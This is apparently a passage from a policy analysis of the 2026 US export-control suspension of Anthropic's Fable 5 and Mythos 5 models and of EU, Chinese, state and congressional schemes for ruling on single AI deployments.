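The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. The concern stated in the letter was diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anonymous sources also described a fear that a China-linked group might use the weakness to access Mythos, but nobody has confirmed this.

If officials believed any of these claims, they had reason to act quickly, because an attacker can exploit a weakness in a service that anyone can join within hours, while writing a rule takes months. Congress had passed no law that let the government suspend a dangerous AI model. Just Security concluded that the department might have no option but one-off private directives unless the administration was willing to consider broader AI safety rules.

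Critics of the action often accept that the government needs such a power. Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, acknowledged that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy (2026) concedes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that security review before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

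Whether the government was right to act so quickly on 12 June depends mainly on what the weakness let people do. If weaker public models could already do the same things, as Anthropic found, the government could have waited a week at almost no risk. Officials may not have known this on the first day, in which case a short stop while they checked would have been defensible. Keeping Fable 5 off for 18 days is much harder to justify, because testers should have needed no more than a few days to repeat the comparison with other models. Unless the government had evidence it has never disclosed, most of the shutdown looks like time spent bargaining.

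### The critics

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The left-leaning Center for American Progress used nearly the same words, but it worried more about a president rewarding friends and punishing enemies than about burdens on business. It gave the hypothetical example of only one political party getting early access to a new model before an election.

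In Congress, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. A Republican, Keith Self, asked whether lawmakers should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Members had already told the department on 18 June that the letter seemed to be a significant new use of export powers, with consequences well beyond one model, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

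Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports smaller developers' fear that Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that developers of open models had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published.

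De Mooy made the most practical criticism, arguing that the government could name the kinds of automated hacking ability that lead to a review while keeping its tests secret. Export rules have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or processor speed that triggered a control, but kept its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons and an appeal to another authority, and would let the developer release the model if the review runs out of time.

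A default of release is reasonable for the hosted models that the framework covers, because the government can still stop them later, but it would be risky for published weights.

### Predictability, capture, drift and speed

The June decisions were hard for developers to predict. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before its launch and still lost both services three days later. The cloud industry, by contrast, had three advisory opinions in its favour. OpenAI limited its launch without knowing how long the limit would last. Predictability improved somewhat in August, when the largest developers heard the terms of a framework, though sources told Axios that its definition of a covered model more or less assumed developers would recognise one when they built it.

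The evidence of regulatory capture is mixed. Large developers commented on the draft framework and small ones mostly didn't, which can lead to rules that favor incumbents. But the government also imposed heavy burdens on two of those large developers, so it was hardly acting on their behalf. The more serious suspicion is that it had political motives. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February and was fighting the company in court, and some observers wondered whether the June letter was part of the same dispute.

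The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against that, because the government restricted its new models too, and both companies' public services were available by 9 July. Still, the two cases differ too much to prove equal treatment. Officials intervened before OpenAI's launch and after Anthropic's, and they have published no comparable findings about the two models. The lists of approved customers are also hard to judge. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access but found no published criteria for choosing them, so a security firm left off the list would have had no way to learn why.

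In less than two months, the government went from a decision about one company to a framework for every leading developer of closed models. A letter to the first company on 12 June led to a request to its competitor on 26 June and to early access for a Google model in July, and the framework was in place by August. This kind of precedent drift took decades in tax and securities law. The 2026 decisions also moved towards tighter control, whereas the property rulings gradually accumulated approvals. This is probably because the government picked these cases, while taxpayers pick the questions they put to the IRS.

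The legal meaning of "export" may also have changed. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI services over the internet could face the same treatment if BIS extends the letter's reasoning. The scope of that reasoning is unclear because the department has neither defended it in court nor disavowed it.

The government did well only on speed, at least when measured in days. It took three days to stop Fable 5, 14 to restore Mythos 5 to selected users and 18 to lift all controls. It cleared GPT-5.6 in 12 days. The older programmes were all much slower. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, so the shutdown covered more than a fifth of the model's time as the company's newest public version.

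The government also could not keep up this pace with a larger caseload. Senior officials, including a cabinet member, gave one company daily attention for two weeks. If six developers had been in the same position at once, most would have had to wait.

### Which faults come from ruling case by case

Anthropic hadn't asked for the 12 June letter, so the episode is little evidence of how firms would use a proper system of rulings. It does show what happens when a government decides about single models without the procedures such a system would have, though some of the problems would have arisen under any case-by-case method.

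| What went wrong | Would any case-by-case system risk this? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers couldn't tell which weakness would get a model shut down | Partly, since one decision never settles every case | Published reasons and a stated threshold |
| The order depended on users' nationality instead of the danger | No | A statute written for dangerous deployments |
| Customers lost both services within hours | Partly, since any emergency power can do this | A duty to consider narrower steps first |
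| No court decided whether the order was lawful | No | A quick appeal that continues after the order ends |
| One company negotiated its own terms under pressure | Yes | Publishing the terms and applying them to others |
| Officials spent weeks on one company | Yes | A general rule once the same question recurs |

The choice of law did the most damage. Export control restricts where things go and who receives them. An American criminal could do as much harm with a weakness in Fable's safeguards as a foreign one, yet the order would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans if it could have identified them. It also cut off a Canadian lawyer who posed no danger. Under a statute about unreasonable risk, officials would have had to ask what the weakness made possible and which service it affected. They might then have given Anthropic a few days to repair the filter, or switched off only the affected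 functions of Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 running.

In one respect, the department's secrecy did more harm than the lack of a statute. The department could have published its reasons in June without any new law. Other developers would then have known whether to search their own models for the same kind of weakness, and critics could have tested the claim that the danger was unusual. As Anthropic pointed out, if every narrow weakness justified a recall, developers could hardly launch anything, because no company knows how to build safeguards without weaknesses. The government presumably uses a less strict standard, but it hasn't said what that standard is.

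An appeal would have mattered only if it had been decided very quickly. Legion's lawsuit was a week old when the controls ended, and a company that has its service back has little reason to keep paying lawyers. Congress could let courts decide whether such an order was legal even after the government withdraws it. Otherwise, the department can issue similar orders against other developers and lift each one before a judge rules. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review and mandatory disclosure of any restriction, and several bills in Congress address parts of this.

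The bargaining is a fault that better law would reduce but not eliminate. Whenever officials decide about one firm, the firm will offer concessions, and officials will be tempted to ask for things unrelated to the problem. Anthropic's new filter addressed the reported weakness, but its promise of computing power for government research did not, however useful the research may be. A regulator could limit this by stating in each decision which risk each condition addresses.

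A general rule would have avoided the bargaining, but the government may not have been able to write a good one in May 2026. A rule requiring suspension after any successful attack on the safeguards would have closed every leading service, while suspension only after serious harm would have come too late. Anthropic said there was still no agreed way to describe the severity of a weakness in safeguards, and in June it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It proposed scoring each weakness by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily people can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. Until regulators and developers agree on a method like this, someone has to judge each case.

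They could have made much of that judgment beforehand. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said publicly that people would probably find ways around the model's safeguards. With a ruling procedure in place, the company could have asked in May what would happen if someone did. The ruling could have set a deadline for repairs, a test for comparing the weakness with what other models can do, and a level of danger at which the service had to stop at once.

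## Laws and bills that allow rulings on single AI deployments

No American statute gave Anthropic a way to ask that question in May 2026, and none did by December. Officials in the European Union, China, Utah and Texas can already make decisions about individual AI services, and several bills in Congress would let the US government do so too. The schemes that let a company ask for a favourable answer mostly cover products built with AI. Most of the laws and bills that cover frontier models let officials stop a model but not promise to take no action against it.

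### Europe's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI. A company developing an AI system applies to the national authority, which has three months to decide. Small firms normally pay nothing. The company and the authority then agree on a written plan for the trial. This plan works like the fact pattern in a ruling, because the company's protection depends on keeping to it.

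During the trial the authority advises the company on what the Act requires, and afterwards it writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its system complies, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account", but the report is not an approval. Authorities may not fine the company under the Act if it kept to the plan and followed their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to fines under data protection law if a data protection authority also supervised the trial and gave guidance. The company still has to compensate anyone the trial harms, and the authority can halt the trial if nobody can bring a serious risk under control.

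The wording seems to limit this protection to the trial, so a company can't count on it once the product is on sale. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to give them another year. Spain started early, choosing 12 systems for a pilot in April 2025.

The EU AI Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, products such as a hiring tool or a medical chatbot. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are separate, and the European Commission enforces them, so a national authority can't rule on them in an exit report. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that its AI Office run another sandbox from 2028 for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a frontier developer's own chatbot.

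### The Commission's powers over single models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can ask the Commission for one kind of ruling, on whether its model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does, which brings extra duties. The developer may argue that its particular model doesn't, and the Commission has to accept or reject the argument. Like the answer on whether Executive Order 14409 covers a model, this ruling settles which duties apply but not whether a deployment is safe enough.

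The Commission can also end a case about a model with systemic risk if the developer offers safety measures that address its concerns. It can make those measures binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Anthropic made several promises but got no such declaration from the Commerce Department in June. A developer has no right to start these talks with the Commission, so it can't use them to obtain an assurance before launch. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how readily it will make such declarations.

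### Waiving rules in Utah and Texas

Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. A company describes its product and the state rules that hinder it. The office can then agree to reduced fines, a period in which the company may correct a violation without penalty, or terms for compensating users. An agreement initially lasts up to 12 months.

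In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. The system asks patients about symptoms and side effects, then renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the system.

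Doctronic gave the state figures from before the trial, when its system proposed the same treatment as a doctor in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. But choosing a treatment is a different task from deciding whether to continue one. The 250 reviews are better evidence because they test the deployment itself. Even so, a system that made a mistake in 1.2 percent of renewals would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 250. That may be good enough for blood pressure pills, especially if doctors keep checking a sample.

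Texas opened a similar programme in January 2026 under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without certain state licences or approvals, and the attorney general cannot take action over rules the state has waived. The company must report every quarter on how the system performs and what the company has done about risks. The state can't waive the act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on systems meant to encourage people to harm themselves.

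Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would extend the idea to federal rules. A company would ask the White House science office to have a regulation waived or changed for its product. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Congress has not passed the bill.

A waiver helps a company only if a specific rule blocks what it wants to do. Doctronic needed one because state law allows only licensed people to prescribe, and a lender with a model like Upstart's might have wanted a waiver of the lending rules. No rule like these stops a developer from offering an unfiltered model to 200 security firms. The developer worries instead that officials will object later under some broad power, and a waiver of a specific regulation wouldn't protect it.

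### Compulsory approval in China

China has the largest programme of decisions on individual AI services. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company can't launch until the regulator accepts the filing, so what is officially a filing is in effect a licence. By the end of 2025 the regulator had accepted 748 services, 446 of them that year. Another 435 applications had gone through a lighter local registration, which is open to products that use an already accepted model. The regulator therefore doesn't repeat the whole review for each product built on the same model.

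China has also published pass marks, which American and European regulators have avoided doing. Under the technical standard for the assessment, a service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones. A developer can run this test itself to estimate whether its service would pass. The marks suit the regulator's main concern, what the service says about politics and other sensitive subjects, but they would be far too loose for cyberattacks. In the example of the 200 security firms, where about 100 requests a day are attempts at misuse, a block that failed 5 percent of the time would let through about five a day.

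The rules don't cover services that the Chinese public can't use. A company could offer a powerful model to selected businesses, or run it internally, without filing. Chinese regulators therefore examine many ordinary chatbots but could miss a restricted service with much more dangerous abilities.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed US proposal for decisions on single models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte's office describes it as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft from June.

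The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it doesn't let a developer ask for a ruling. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model materially contributes, in a single incident, to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons that isn't publicly available elsewhere, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model.

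The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to the time when a specified safeguard is missing, instead of stopping the whole model. The secretary could close a public service while letting vetted defenders keep their access, which the government failed to do on 12 June. Each order must describe the circumstances that create the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any repair that would remove the danger. A developer that receives such an order learns in writing which deployment the secretary would accept, much as it would from a ruling, but only after the secretary has stopped the original one.

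| Step | Time limit in the July text |
|---|---|
| Provisional order, on a preliminary judgment | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Developer's request for a hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the order |
| Secretary's decision after the hearing | Within 30 days of the request |
| Final order, with written findings | Lapses after 90 days, renewable on new findings |
| Answer to a developer's request to lift an order | Within 14 days |

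At the hearing, the secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. That would be a large improvement on the letter Anthropic received. But a court couldn't review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, unless the developer challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. Under this bill, the secretary could have imposed and lifted the 18-day controls on Fable 5 without a judge reviewing them or the public reading the reasons.

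The definition of catastrophic risk might have protected Anthropic better than the procedure. Anthropic found that less capable public models could do what the weakness in Fable 5 allowed. If that is right, people could get the same help elsewhere.

The bill would also forbid any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model by other means if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the official's reason. A developer could sue at once over an order that broke this rule. But the rule would not cover orders issued for other reasons. In his letter, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A later secretary could give the same reason, use export law again and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply.

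An order would automatically cover fine-tuned and otherwise modified versions of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. Unlike a permission, a prohibition shouldn't end when the system changes, because the developer could then evade it by retraining the model slightly.

The emergency power would hardly matter for the service to 200 security firms, because one successful misuse a day could do a lot of damage over a year without any single incident reaching $1 billion. Under other parts of the bill, the developer would have to report its risk assessments and their results when it launched the model, though it could send them only to the government if the launch was confidential for security reasons. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. At least every six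 months, the verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would disclose about as much as it would in a request for a ruling, but a favourable assessment wouldn't stop anyone from suing it or the government from acting against it.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the sponsors' summary, a new under secretary could raise that threshold, but the summary doesn't mention a power to lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer operations than that, the bill would not cover them.

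The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had passed a committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the bill, and by 4 December Obernolte had not formally joined the new version (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

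The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Safety groups had attacked a broader restriction in the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake". Leaving states free to add duties protects the public if the federal regulator is weak, but it also makes any federal assurance less useful to a developer.

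### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a different bill in September. It would impose a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

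Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. A developer would probably answer with something like a safety case. If the secretary had to accept or reject it in writing, the exchange would amount to a ruling, but the reported terms don't require the secretary to respond. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Hashim and colleagues did not include the draft among the three serious frontier bills they counted in December.

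In 2026, Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model only if a court found an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act before any court review, which might come months later. Anthropic had lost two services because of an unexplained letter, so its preference for going to court first is unsurprising. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so waiting for a court need not make the government act too late. The standard of proof is a harder problem. On the first day of an emergency, officials may have only a worrying test result, and a judge who knows little about AI would have to decide whether it shows an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could accept weaker evidence for a stop of a few days and require much stronger evidence for a longer one.

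### Approval before release

The other two bills that Hashim and colleagues counted would let the government intervene earlier. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is licensing, so it would also apply to developers who expect leniency after launch.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators who had worked with a model during its development could answer much faster than a team that first saw it days before launch. But they would also depend on the company's staff for explanations every day, and regulatory capture often begins with that kind of dependence.

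The sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the rest would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, and at that pace a developer would release six more models before the evaluators began work. None of these bills was law in early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass by the start of January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

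### Private certifiers

Government testers are scarce, so Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed leaving most oversight to private bodies. A government commission would license these bodies, and each would publish its own safety standards. A developer could choose a body, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, over a user's misuse of its model. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. Even with the protection, it could face claims under other laws, such as consumer protection statutes, and claims over harm from its own use of a model.

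Agency rulings usually leave private plaintiffs free to sue, but certification would protect developers from those suits at the victims' expense. Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network, whose providers don't pay when a customer uses the service for fraud. The comparison is reasonable for a general chatbot but much weaker for a restricted service, because that developer vets each customer, reads the records and can close an account within hours. Ball also considers milder versions, such as ending the protection for incidents that cause more than $500 million in damage, or presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

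Certification would apply to the company, not to any one deployment. Ball argues that models already change almost weekly, so a legal category based on "the model" soon goes out of date, while the company remains. A certified company wouldn't have to ask again after every update, which was the problem Upstart had. But its most dangerous service would get the same protection as its safest.

One objection is that certifiers would compete on leniency, since developers choose them and can switch. Ball replies that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection. Developers would therefore avoid a certifier known to be lax, because they could lose their own protection after another client's disaster.

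Whether the reply works depends on how many clients the certifier has, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a lax certifier saves each client $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost a client $500 million. Staying pays as long as the yearly chance of revocation is below 4 percent. If each client has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster that exposes the certifier, a sole client stays. With five clients, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 4.9 percent, so leaving pays, as Ball predicts.

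This assumes that the commission always revokes the licence. Revocation would remove protection from five developers at once, perhaps most of the leading companies, and Ball admits that it is a blunt instrument meant for serious misconduct. If the commission held back half the time, the risk would drop to about 2.5 percent and all five would stay with the certifier. The leniency problem would then have moved from the developers to their certifiers. The commission would be more willing to impose a smaller penalty, such as barring a lax certifier from taking new clients, but that would also give existing clients less reason to leave.

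The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed private bodies, but it would limit lawsuits against them instead of against developers. A victim could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Apart from losing its licence, a verifier would risk little by being too lenient with the company that hired it. As the bill's main safeguard, the under secretary could order a further assessment at any time to check the verifier's findings. This could expose a lax verifier before a disaster, whereas the threat in Ball's proposal depends largely on the commission acting after one. These checks would work only if the government had experts able to tell a good assessment from a bad one.

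An Illinois bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in June would require third-party audits, and Virginia has ordered officials to study whether independent verification would work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

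### Which schemes reach frontier models

| Scheme | Can a company ask before launch? | What officials can do | What the company gains | Does it reach frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Yes | Guide a trial or stop it | No fines if it follows the guidance | No, only products |
| Commission powers | Only about whether a model poses systemic risk | Require safety measures, restrict or recall a model | A declaration can end a case | Yes |
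| Utah and Texas | Yes | Relax or waive state rules | Lower fines, time to correct mistakes or freedom from waived rules | Only through a product in that state |
| China's filing | It must | Accept or refuse a service | Permission to launch | Yes, if the Chinese public can use the service |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Yes | Waive federal rules | Freedom from those rules for two years or more | Only where a federal rule is in the way |
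| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Suspend or restrict a model | A hearing, and later a court | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | It must | Approve or refuse a release | Permission to release | Yes |
| Ball's certification | Yes | License private certifiers | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | Yes, through the developer |

None of the government schemes in the table lets a developer choose to seek a ruling on a frontier deployment and then protects the developer if it follows that ruling. Sandboxes come from fields such as medicine and finance, where detailed rules keep new products out and companies want relief from those rules. Legislators turned to frontier models later, mainly because they feared a disaster, so they concentrated on powers to intervene.

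The FRONTIER Act would need only a modest addition to provide such a ruling. A developer could describe a deployment and ask which circumstances would lead the secretary to restrict it. The secretary's answer would cover what an emergency order must contain: the dangerous circumstances, the repair that would remove the danger and the conditions for lifting a restriction. The bill's reporting duties would give developers less reason to avoid asking for a ruling. The secretary would have to do this work before an emergency, and the new office would need enough staff to answer before the developer replaced the model.
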